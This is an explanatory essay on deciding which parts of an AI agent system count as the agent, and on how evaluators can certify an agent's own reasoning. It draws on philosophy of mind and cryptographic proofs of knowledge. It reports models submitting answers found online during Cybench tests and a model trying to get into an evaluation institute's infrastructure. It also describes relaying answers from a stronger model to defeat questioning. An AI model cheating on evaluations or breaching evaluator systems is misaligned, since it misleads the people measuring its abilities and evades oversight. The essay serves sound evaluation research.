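# Deciding What Counts as an AI Agent's Own Reasoning: Tools, Retrieval, Subagents and Memorized Solutions

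## What is being certified, and why a correct answer does not settle it

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it search the web, run programs, keep files and start other agents. Such agents now solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. People who receive a solution from one usually ask whether it is correct, but sometimes they also need to know whether the agent worked it out itself. A small combinatorics problem is enough to show that these are separate questions.

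The problem is to show that among any six people, three all know each other or three are all strangers, where acquaintance is mutual. Let Ana be one of the six. Each of the other five either knows Ana or is a stranger to her, so at least three know her or at least three are strangers to her. Suppose three know her. If any two of those three know each other, they and Ana make three mutual acquaintances. If no two of them do, the three are mutual strangers. If three are strangers to Ana instead, the same argument works with "knows" and "is a stranger to" swapped.

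An agent could deliver a correct proof in at least five ways. It could derive the argument about Ana step by step from the statement. It could run a solver, a program that computes an answer by a fixed procedure, to check every possible pattern of acquaintance among six people. It could look up one of the many copies of the proof online. It could delegate the problem to another agent and pass on whatever comes back. Or it could recall the proof from a textbook in its training data. The final text may be the same in every case, since even an agent that used a solver can write a tidy argument afterward. A grader who reads only the proof will rightly mark all five correct.

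### The parts of an agent system

These routes use different parts of the system. Developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. If the network has memorized a textbook proof, the proof is stored in those weights. Further training then turns the network into an assistant or an agent. The *bare model* is the trained network alone, without tools, search or other agents.

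A model works on the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take in at one time, including instructions, the problem and results from earlier steps. Most current models also write intermediate text before they answer or act. This *written reasoning* joins the context window, so later steps can build on it. The network retains nothing else between steps. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott repeats a comparison with human memory in which the weights resemble know-how, a searchable document store resembles knowledge of facts, and intermediate text resembles the working memory a person uses to hold a short list of numbers. The comparison is loose, because weights hold facts and whole proofs as well as skills. This is a problem for evaluators, because a model draws on the same weights whether it derives the six-people proof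 or recites it, and taking away every tool does not separate the two.

The *harness*, sometimes called the scaffold, is the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as building the context that the model receives, handling its tool calls, checking its outputs and deciding when to retry or stop. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter, a solver, or a *proof assistant* like Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. *Retrieval* means fetching text from outside the model while it works, from the web, a document store or saved notes. A *subagent* is an agent launched by another agent, with its own context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a harness in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator built complete applications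 over several hours. It is not obvious which of the three, if any, worked out the design.

Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's success comes from the harness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, under one standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Six leading models under the standard harness differed by only 4.9 points, and adding a single search subagent reversed the order of two models. By contrast, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%, across more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains.

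The difference between the two designs probably explains most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks and to models of similar strength, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues compared three models of quite unequal strength under two simple harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports both patterns. Under the same harness, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the later Opus 4 raised the score on software tasks from 49.0% to 73.2%, while GPT-4o's score ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. On either account, a score for the whole system does not show what the model contributed.

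### Outcome goals and own-reasoning goals

"Produce a correct proof" is an *outcome goal* because any correct proof meets it, whatever its origin. An agent meets an *own-reasoning goal* only if it does the thinking that yields the solution. To judge whether it has, an evaluator first needs a *boundary*, a stated list of which parts of the system count as the agent and which count as outside help. The evaluator can write this list without settling the long philosophical debate about where a mind ends.

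Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing, makes a related distinction between outcome and transcript. The outcome is the final state of the world after a run. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The transcript is the full record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. An evaluator can grade an outcome goal from the outcome, but needs at least the transcript for an own-reasoning goal, and often more, because a model can recall a proof from its weights without making a tool call.

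People most often care whether an agent's reasoning is its own because they want to measure its ability. Maia Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. The paper defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. One benchmark CAISI used, Cybench, asks agents to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. CAISI found four runs in which an OpenAI model solved a challenge with an answer it had found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag printed there. The flag was correct, but it was evidence of skill at searching rather than at breaking into systems.

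Such successes were rare, at 0.3% of the Cybench logs, though Hamin and Edelman give that figure as a lower bound. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it some of the time, and that searching the internet for solutions was one of the common methods.

A second motive has less to do with scores and more to do with what an AI might do to reach an answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) recounts a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. Writers on AI alignment have therefore looked for goals that restrict means as well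 as results. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an AI that paints cars pink, takes no more resources than the job needs and asks its user before developing new technology.

An own-reasoning goal seems to be a weak restriction of this kind when used alone. A solution taken from outside would not count, but Bostrom's AI could truthfully say that it did all the thinking itself, on hardware it had made part of itself. The goal limits the agent's means only if the agent's boundary and budget are fixed in advance. Smaller versions of the problem already occur. AISI describes a test that a configuration error had made unsolvable, in which the model wrote and ran code on an external service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

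How an agent reached its answer also affects what an evaluator can expect from it next time. If it derived the six-people proof, the evaluator has some reason to expect it to handle a related problem that nobody has published. If it copied the proof, the evaluator has learned only that it can find things. This may not matter for an agent that will always have a search engine and will only meet problems with published answers, but it matters in research. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of their records agents gathered evidence and then went on without using it, and that agents revised a belief after a result contradicted it in only 26%. In the hardest domains, the chance that four to six repeated attempts would all succeed fell below 5%. Scoring the final answers could not have detected the lapses in reasoning. The exact rates deserve some caution, because the models in that study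 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS) are well behind those of late 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the reasoning steps. The argument that a right answer can come from careless reasoning does not depend on those rates.

Credit is the reason that causes public disputes. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* (2025), the model had located existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had used "open" to mean only that he did not know of a solution. Locating the papers was useful, but readers took "found" to mean "solved".

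The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt has tried to prevent such confusion by labeling every paragraph of a paper as human-written or AI-written, with links to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports the experiment and asks why it should matter who contributed what. Trott's answer is practical: a language model with a calculator does arithmetic more reliably than the same model alone, and someone choosing software for a math tutor needs to know which setup produced the good results.

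### When the route does not matter

People can often use a result without knowing whose reasoning produced it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. A number theorist can use the theorem without knowing which steps came from Alpöge, Claude, or another source. Someone does have to read the statement at the top of the file to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean cannot, but this is also a check on the result and doesn't require knowing who produced it.

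Anthropic's guide likewise recommends that most tests of agents grade what the agent produced, not the steps it took. Anthropic's engineers had found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls failed agents that reached the goal by a valid route nobody had anticipated. The advice is good for tasks such as booking flights and fixing bugs.

An evaluator can decide whether the source of a solution matters by imagining that the agent turned out to have copied it. If no one would then change a score, a forecast, a permission or an author list, the goal was an outcome goal, and the evaluator doesn't need to ask whether the reasoning was the agent's own.

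### Checking the output and checking the process

Where the question remains, it calls for a different kind of evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the thing produced, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can work through its claims (output) or ask about its peer review and the reputation of the professors behind it (process). Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, give a nearly pure example of output checking. Anyone can multiply the supposed prime factors of a number and see whether they give that number, no matter who supplied them.

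Most real checking mixes the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem clever enough to invent it. If Bob were far cleverer, the same story would be weaker evidence.

Carlsmith wants to know whether an output is good, and examines the process when the output is too hard to judge directly. Certifying an agent's own reasoning means finding out about the process even when the output is easy to judge. Anyone can check the six-people proof completely in two minutes, but rereading it will not show how the agent produced it.

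An evaluator can, however, ask for more outputs. An *understanding test* is meant to show that the examinee grasps why a solution works and did not merely deliver it. The evaluator checks each answer as usual, then treats the whole set as evidence of how the agent reached the solution. To draw that inference, the evaluator must rule out every *rival explanation*, meaning any way the agent could have passed without doing the reasoning. For example, an agent with a search engine can look up the test answers as easily as it looked up the proof.

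People, too, can deliver a solution without fully understanding it, or understand one they did not find. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and acknowledged that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Questioning him about those parts at the time would have revealed a fair amount about who had done what, but nothing about whether the proof was correct. Conversely, a student who read the argument about Ana last week may explain every line of it without having discovered any. A good examination result supports the claim that the agent understands the solution now, but further evidence is needed to show that the agent found it. An evaluator should decide at the start which of these two claims to certify.

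The work then goes in this order:

1. State the claim: which solution, and whether the agent found it, understands it, or both.
2. Choose the boundary and write it down.
3. Establish what questioning could show under that boundary.
4. Settle each kind of help: solvers, retrieval, subagents and people, memorized solutions.
5. Inspect the record of the run.
6. Examine the agent, cutting off whatever lies outside the boundary.

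## Choosing which parts of the system count as the agent

Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns of acquaintance. An agent could write a short program to check that every pattern contains three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. Whether the agent worked out the answer itself depends on whether the Python interpreter that ran the program is part of the agent. Philosophers have argued about the human version of this question since the 1990s, using examples such as notebooks, calculators and spouses with good memories. They have not settled it, but their arguments cover most of the possible reasons for including a part in the agent or leaving it out.

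### Parity, and whether a connected thing is a part

The modern debate starts with Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). In one of its examples, a Tetris player must judge whether a falling shape fits a slot. Rotating the shape in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant performs the same rotation. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button seems to differ from it mainly in location. This comparison leads to the *parity principle*, under which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking while it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head.

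The second example concerns memory. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Four features of the case support this. When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily access its contents, he automatically accepts what he reads, and the entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary.

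In *Supersizing the mind* (2008), Clark applies these conditions to several cases. The notebook and the implant pass, a book in a home library fails, and other people pass only in rare cases. Google on a phone fails because users do not automatically believe its results and have not endorsed them beforehand.

For an AI agent, the trained network takes the place of the head. Written reasoning passes the test easily, since we would readily count the same intermediate steps if they happened within the network, and they remain available to the model as it continues. The program that checks 32,768 patterns also seems to pass, because a person who ran through every case mentally would be thinking. Many people will object that this test counts too much as thinking. *Extended Cognition* (2019), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this worry, called "cognitive bloat", among the main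 objections to the theory.

Adams and Aizawa raise a different objection in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They argue that being connected to a process does not make something part of it. A nerve releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, and illustrate it with a parody of Clark's view in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

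On their view, a process is cognitive because of its own nature. It must involve *non-derived content*, which is meaning that does not come from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed on it, whereas a thought can be about a tree without any such agreement. Cognition must also consist of certain kinds of causal process, which on present evidence occur in brains and not in tools.

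Clark replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex does not see anything, yet it is part of the monkey's seeing. Likewise, a pencil doesn't have to think to be part of someone's thinking, but it does have to play the right role in a larger routine. He answers the demand for non-derived content by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed pages and read them later. The words in those pictures have only conventional meanings, but most people would still call the pictures part of the Martians' memory.

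This answers the pencil joke fairly well, but it leaves a question about ownership open. Clark has also suggested that close coupling shows who *owns* a part. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, objects that ownership does not settle whether the part is a tool or a cognitive process. This distinction is useful for AI agents because copies and solvers raise opposite problems. A copy of the model does the same kind of processing as the original, so the only doubt is whether its work belongs to the agent that launched it. A solver built into the harness belongs to the agent as much as any tool could, but it may still be only a tool.

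Requiring non-derived content is much less useful to an evaluator, because researchers do not agree that a language model has any. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The argument from causal processes is also out of date. Adams and Aizawa supported it by saying that brains can handle language and recognize faces in varied conditions, while consumer devices such as personal computers and cell phones cannot. Those devices now run programs that do both. An evaluator who adopted their test would have to decide whether the network thinks at all before asking whether the solver is part of it.

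### Cognition as the work of a lasting system

Robert Rupert accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings when they think, but denies that this makes the surroundings part of the thinking. His *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) argues by analogy that nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert also warns that counting every relevant object as a part could produce a huge number of systems, many of them short-lived. Clark quotes a later example of this problem, in which developmental psychologists would have as much reason to study a two-year-old together with the ball she bounced one day as to study the same child from ages two to six.

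Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, notes that psychologists find stable patterns in how people perform even when experimenters change the materials. He argues that the best explanation is that at least one integrated cognitive system lies inside the skin. A theory that includes this system can already describe the person as *using* Scrabble tiles or a notebook, so, he argues, adding a second, larger system made of the person and the tiles explains nothing further.

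Rupert also offers a measure of integration:

1. For each kind of intelligent behavior, list the mechanisms that have contributed to it.
2. For every group of two or more of these, work out how probable it is that some members contribute, given that the rest do.
3. Rank all the probabilities and keep those above the natural gap between high and low.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears among the groups that remain. Those that appear often make up the system.

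The number of probabilities to calculate grows quickly. Four mechanisms and one kind of behavior already give 50: 12 from the pairs, 24 from the groups of three and 14 from the full set.

Suppose the measure is applied to an AI agent that has done ten kinds of work, from booking flights to proving theorems. The network and its written reasoning contribute to all ten, so they appear in high-scoring groups for every kind. A solver might contribute to 90% of the theorem-proving tasks and score highly there, but if it contributes to nothing else, it will rarely appear in the overall count and will probably not be included in the system. A search tool that contributes to nine of the ten kinds could well be included.

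Rupert accepts results of this sort in principle, because the measure does not depend on where a part is located, so an external part could satisfy it. Such results are awkward for judging whether reasoning is the agent's own, since search is one of the easiest ways to obtain someone else's solution. The measure also requires a subject with a wide range of abilities, and Rupert says that without one "all bets are off". It therefore cannot determine which parts belong to an agent that only proves theorems.

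Clark's main reply is that the brain also assembles temporary groups of parts, and no one denies that these are cognitive just because they are short-lived. He cites experiments in which Wayne Gray and colleagues asked people to program a simulated video recorder. Some participants could read the program details at a glance, others had to click a gray box to uncover them, and others had memorized them beforehand. People used whichever source was faster, even by milliseconds, and even when that meant relying on an imperfect memory instead of a perfect display. Clark concludes that human thinking is centered on the organism but not confined to it.

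The experiments show that people choose among sources without favoring what is in their heads. Rupert can agree and still say that one internal system makes the choice, and Clark grants that the brain recruits the sources. Similarly, when an agent has a solver, the model decides to call the solver and writes the problem in the solver's language, and the solver carries out the search. An evaluator can credit the model with making the call and writing the problem without deciding what to credit with the search.

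### Credit for a success

Under credit theories of knowledge, whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends on what produced it. John Greco, one of their main defenders, holds that a person knows something when they believe the truth *because of* their own cognitive ability, much as a hit is an archer's achievement if it came from skill rather than a gust of wind. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that epistemologists who hold such views usually assume these abilities are inside the knower's head. The theory of extended cognition challenges that assumption.

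The best-known objection is Jennifer Lackey's case of a visitor to Chicago who asks a stranger for directions. The visitor comes to know the way, but the stranger's knowledge explains most of the success. Greco answers that a soccer player who scores from a brilliant pass still deserves credit for the goal. Duncan Pritchard requires only that the person's ability explain the success to a significant degree.

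Krist Vaesen raises the same difficulty for tools. In his example, an airport inspector spots a bomb mainly because a new scanner was designed to keep inspectors alert. Orestis Palermos replies that a tool can become part of a person's ability if the two continuously affect each other. For instance, one device turns camera images into patterns of touch on a blind person's skin. The wearer moves the camera, the sensations change, and the wearer moves again in response.

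Lackey's visitor is in much the same position as an agent that looks up the proof about Ana. The visitor ends up knowing the way, although someone else plainly worked out the route. This is a problem for a theory that explains knowledge in terms of credit, but not for judging whether reasoning is an agent's own, which only requires identifying who did the reasoning. The idea of credit therefore seems to suit own-reasoning goals better than it suits the purpose philosophers designed it for.

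Crediting whichever part best explains a success also has a weakness, because the best explanation depends on the comparison. If ten agents have the same solver and only one succeeds, that agent's model probably explains the difference, but if one model succeeds with the solver and fails without it, the solver explains the difference. Whoever assesses the system has to choose the comparison, and the choice depends on what they want to find out.

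### Letting the purpose decide

Clark makes a similar point about experiments on people. A psychologist who wants to know what the brain can do alone might stop participants from counting on their fingers. One who wants to know what the whole body can do might allow fingers and take away the paper. One who wants to know how people actually solve the problem should not assume that the skin marks the relevant limit. Clark also believes that Otto's mind really does include the notebook, so for him the boundary is not only a matter of choice. But an evaluator can choose a boundary to suit the question without accepting that claim about minds. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treats the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and does not commit to stronger claims about minds.

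A developer could widen the boundary after a run to include everything the agent used. For people, Clark guards against this by first identifying the person, as a lasting center of perception and action with reasonably stable goals, and only then asking which mechanisms produced a performance. This is harder for AI agents, because the same weights can run in many harnesses and in thousands of copies at once, and they have no body to mark a center. The practical safeguard is to write the boundary down before the run and publish it with the result.

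The table applies each principle to six kinds of help. The philosophers were writing about people, so the verdicts extend their views to AI agents, and some are debatable.

| Kind of help | Parity principle and Otto's conditions | Adams and Aizawa | Rupert | Credit theories | Purpose that would include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Inside | Text outside; processing inside if the network has non-derived content | Inside | The agent's | Measuring the model without tools |
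| Saved notes | Inside if the agent wrote, uses and trusts them | Outside | Inside only if most kinds of work use them | The agent's if it worked out their contents | Measuring work over many sessions |
| Solver | Inside while it runs | Outside | Outside if few kinds of work use it | Split: the agent sets up the problem, the solver searches | Measuring skill at setting up problems for a machine |
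| Search engine | Outside | Outside | Inside only if most kinds of work use it | The search is the agent's, the solution its author's | Measuring what a product delivers |
| Copy of the model | Inside by parity, rarely by Otto's conditions | Same nature as the original; ownership open | Inside only if most kinds of work use it | The copy's, unless the group is the agent | Measuring a group of agents |
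| Memorized solution | Inside, though the fourth condition is doubtful | Inside if the network's processing is | Inside, as part of the network's memory | The recall is the agent's, the solution its author's | Measuring what the model knows |

Taking a majority vote across the columns would be a mistake, because the principles are answers to somewhat different questions. The last row is the clearest example. Under every principle about where thinking happens, a memorized solution is in the same place as the rest of the network's processing. Only the credit theories give a reason to treat it differently from a solution the network has just derived.

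### Where the computation happened and who first did the reasoning

The extended-mind debate offers little help with memorized solutions because both sides deliberately set history aside. Clark and Chalmers contrast their theory with an older one on which the meaning of someone's word "water" depends partly on that person's past surroundings. They focus on parts of the world that play an active role now. Only the fourth of their conditions in Otto's case is historical, and they are not firmly committed to it. No one could have a mental image of a car if cars had never been invented, but Adams and Aizawa similarly regard this as a fact about the image's history, not about what it consists of.

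An evaluator has to ask about both. The *location* of the reasoning is the part of the system that did the computation during the run. Its *origin* is whoever first did the thinking that the solution contains. The proof about Ana can combine the two in four ways, taking the network and its written reasoning as the agent:

- The model derives the proof step by step. The computation is inside the boundary and the reasoning is the agent's own.
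- The model recites a textbook proof from its weights. The computation is inside, but the reasoning is the textbook author's.
- The model rereads a proof that it derived yesterday and saved to a file. The file is outside the boundary, but the reasoning originated with the agent.
- The model downloads a proof from a website. The proof comes from outside, and so does the reasoning.

An evaluator can control where the reasoning happens, for instance by removing a solver or disconnecting the network. Controlling where a solution came from is much harder, because training ended before the test began and even the narrowest definition of the agent includes the weights, which may hold memorized solutions.

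The question of origin must be about the particular solution, not every skill that went into it. A model's new proof can still be its own even if the model learned from human writing how to split a problem into cases, just as a mathematician's new proof can be her own even though she learned algebra at school.

What an evaluator needs to know depends on the claim. To certify that the agent *found* the solution, the evaluator needs to know both where the solution came from and which parts of the system count as the agent. To certify that the agent *understands* the solution, the evaluator can accept that it was borrowed but must still know which parts of the system are producing the explanations.

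### The unit of analysis in recent reviews

Recent surveys of agent design mostly leave each study to state where it draws the boundary. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether researchers should study the model, the whole system, or the system in its environment. They note that a system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, agents that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once their designers added explicit reasoning and verification steps. Their textbook also compares a harness's stored logs and facts to Otto's notebook. If an agent keeps a map of its surroundings in a file, van Duijn and colleagues say, the "world model" belongs to the system rather than the network, and people can inspect it directly.

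They also compare the evidence available for each unit. For bare models, researchers have tested behavior, decoded some of what the networks represent internally, and in a few cases changed those representations to see whether the behavior changed too. For agents studied in interaction, the evidence is almost entirely behavioral. An evaluator who draws a wide boundary therefore has less evidence about how the system reached its answer, and cannot assume that findings about the bare model apply to the larger system.

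Zhou and colleagues describe a shift in where developers put an agent's abilities, from the weights to the context window and then to the harness. Following the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, they argue that an external aid often changes the task itself. A shopping list, for example, lets the shopper recognize the items instead of recalling them, which is easier but doesn't improve the shopper's memory. In the same way, a harness for a software agent can give the same model an easier problem by supplying a memory of the project, documents that set out standard procedures (often called skills), and fixed formats for calling tools.

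The boundary has to cover instructions and documents as well as programs. Suppose the harness loads a skill document that says, "In problems about acquaintances, pick one person and divide the others into two groups." That sentence is most of the proof about Ana, so a person did the central piece of reasoning before the run began. A list of tools could easily omit the document because it runs no computation.

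### Four boundaries

Four boundaries are enough for most evaluations. Each includes everything in the one before it.

| Boundary | What counts as the agent | What an understanding test must rule out |
|---|---|---|
| *Model boundary* | The bare model and its written reasoning | Help from solvers, other agents or retrieval; memorized solutions |
| *Solver boundary* | The above, plus solvers, including code interpreters, algebra systems and proof assistants | Help from other agents or retrieval; memorized solutions; solutions already stored in a solver's library |
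| *Subagent boundary* | The above, plus the agents it launches, under the same limits | Retrieval by any of the agents; solutions memorized by any of their models; help from agents it did not launch |
| *Full-system boundary* | The above, plus retrieval from the web, document stores and saved notes | Solutions that someone else worked out, wherever the system got them; live help from people or outside agents |

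Even the model boundary needs a little harness software to feed the model's text back to it. This software counts as part of the agent as long as it only passes text along. Instructions, hints and skill documents written by people count as outside help under all four boundaries, except for the problem statement and anything else the evaluator lists as allowed. Saved notes count as retrieval even if the agent wrote them, because a later reader often cannot tell where their contents came from. An evaluator who wants to allow notes from the same run can add them to the list.

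Under the model boundary, the interpreter's search through the 32,768 patterns counts as outside help, and the agent has shown only that it can reduce the problem to a finite check. Under the solver boundary, the agent has established the result itself, but it still may not be able to explain *why* the result is true, because an exhaustive check shows only that there are no exceptions.

The full-system boundary is the easiest to misuse. A proof downloaded from a website arrives through part of the agent, so an evaluator who checks only which component supplied it would count it as the agent's own reasoning, and the own-reasoning goal would be no different from an outcome goal. But the website's author is not part of the system. An evaluator can include the search engine in the agent and still treat the reasoning on the pages it finds as other people's.

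The purpose of the evaluation should determine which of the four boundaries to use. A laboratory comparing two networks needs the model boundary, because otherwise the harness may account for a difference in results. Someone forecasting how an agent will do on unpublished research problems would usually choose the solver or subagent boundary, since the agent will have those tools but will find no published answers. A school choosing math tutoring software can use the full system, and may not be trying to measure the agent's own reasoning.

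The last two boundaries also need a limit on running time and hardware, or the agent could keep adding to itself as Bostrom's AI does. A usable statement might read: "The agent is this version of the model, its written reasoning, and a Python interpreter with no internet connection, running for up to four hours on one machine. It receives the problem statement and the attached instructions, and everything else counts as outside help."

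## What questioning can show about who holds the solution

Suppose an evaluator has written down a boundary and asks the agent about its proof. Good answers show that something can supply them, but it may not be the agent. Cryptographers have worked on a precise version of this problem since the 1980s. A website that identifies users by secret keys needs a way to check that a user holds the key without the user revealing it. The cryptographers' methods show what questions can establish, and how much depends on whom the examinee can contact.

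### Proofs of knowledge

A *proof of knowledge* is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that it holds a secret. Anyone given the secret, called the *witness*, must be able to check it against some public fact, as anyone can check the prime factors of a public number by multiplying them.

A prover might store such a secret scrambled or in pieces, so a search through its memory could miss it. The standard definition of knowing the secret is therefore based on what someone else could get out of the prover. It uses an *extractor*, a procedure that can run the prover, save its state partway through, and later *rewind* it to that point and send a different message. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of methods for verifying computations, states that the extractor must recover the secret at least as often as the prover convinces the verifier. If an extractor can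 do this, a prover that can convince the verifier must have had the secret in some form, because the extractor had nowhere else to get it.

In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues describe Schnorr's protocol as the best-known example of a common type of three-message protocol. The following example uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Because 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1, exponents of 2 that differ by 11 give the same result. The prover's secret is the exponent 7, and the public number is 13, because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

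1. The prover picks a random exponent, say 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 3.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random exponent: 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Subtracting 22 leaves 3, and the prover sends that.
4. The verifier checks that 2^3 equals 16 × 13^3. The left side is 8. On the right, 13^3 leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 also leaves 8, so the verifier accepts.

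With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trying all eleven exponents. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so there are far too many exponents to try. The answer in step 3 does not reveal the secret either, because the random exponent masks it.

Suppose an extractor rewinds the prover to the moment just after it sent 16, and sends the challenge 4 instead of 3. The prover answers 4 × 7 + 4 = 32, which becomes 10. Both answers contain the same mask, so subtracting the earlier answer, 3, from the new one removes the mask and leaves the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. (If the challenges differ by more than 1, the extractor also divides by the difference.) In a real conversation the verifier can't rewind the prover, so it doesn't learn the secret. The proof relies only on the fact that an extractor could have recovered it.

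A prover without the secret can guess the challenge in advance and choose a first message that lets it answer that challenge. With eleven possible challenges, this works one time in eleven, and the chance of it working five times in a row is one in 161,051. A prover that can answer two different challenges after the same first message has the secret, whether or not it stores the number 7 anywhere.

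A student cannot unhear a question, so rewinding a human prover is only a thought experiment. An evaluator can rewind a language model by saving the context window, asking one follow-up question, restoring the saved text, and asking a different one, although this restores only the parts of the system that the evaluator saved.

### Relayed answers

The definition assumes that the prover talks to no one else. In an example from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both face brilliant play because they are in effect playing each other, so Jones needs no skill at chess.

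Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that cryptographers call this trick the "mafia fraud". An impostor who wants to pass as Alice forwards each of the verifier's challenges to Alice, who thinks she is identifying herself to the impostor, and sends her answers back to the verifier. In the small example, the impostor receives the challenge 3, passes it on, and returns the correct answer without learning that the secret is 7. In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. Shieber gives a six-line program that could pass two of these tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other.

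Asking harder questions, or more of them, does not expose a relay, because whoever is at the other end can answer those too. An AI agent with an open connection to a stronger model is in Jones's position, and the evaluator could question it all day without finding out that it was relaying the answers.

### Limiting outside contact

In *Isolated Proofs of Knowledge and Isolated Zero Knowledge*, Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs study what a verifier can establish when the prover has some outside contact. They call everything outside the prover its *environment* and require the secret to come from the prover alone. The extractor may rewind the prover, but not the environment.

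Like a boundary, this rule separates the prover from its environment. An evaluator who adopts the model boundary treats a subagent as part of the environment. Under the subagent boundary, the subagent is part of the prover, so a full rewind would have to restore its state too.

If contact is unlimited, a protocol can meet this standard only if the prover more or less reveals the secret to the verifier. A relaying prover sees only the messages that pass between the verifier and the real holder. If an extractor could work out the secret from those messages, so could the verifier after any ordinary run.

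Damgård and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can exchange at most ℓ bits with its environment from the first challenge to the last answer. The protocol has to be longer than ℓ bits, or the prover could relay all of it. They prove that a suitable protocol exists for every limit ℓ and every kind of secret that a computer can check efficiently.

The simplest construction repeats a three-message protocol like Schnorr's ℓ + κ times in a row, with a one-bit challenge each time. The parameter κ sets the acceptable risk of error. With ℓ = 10 and κ = 20, there are 30 rounds. After a successful run, the extractor goes back to each round and sends the other bit. If the prover answers correctly without contacting anyone, the extractor has answers to both challenges for the same first message and can compute the secret.

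To cheat, a prover must pass without the extractor recovering anything. In every round, it must therefore answer the bit it receives correctly and be unable to answer the other bit without help. If it succeeds on two different challenge sequences, it answers correctly whichever bit it receives in the round where they first differ, so to escape the extractor it must ask for help in both cases. It can ask for help in at most ten rounds of any run, so it succeeds on at most 2^10 = 1,024 of the 2^30 (about a billion) possible sequences. The chance that the verifier picks one of those 1,024 is about one in a million.

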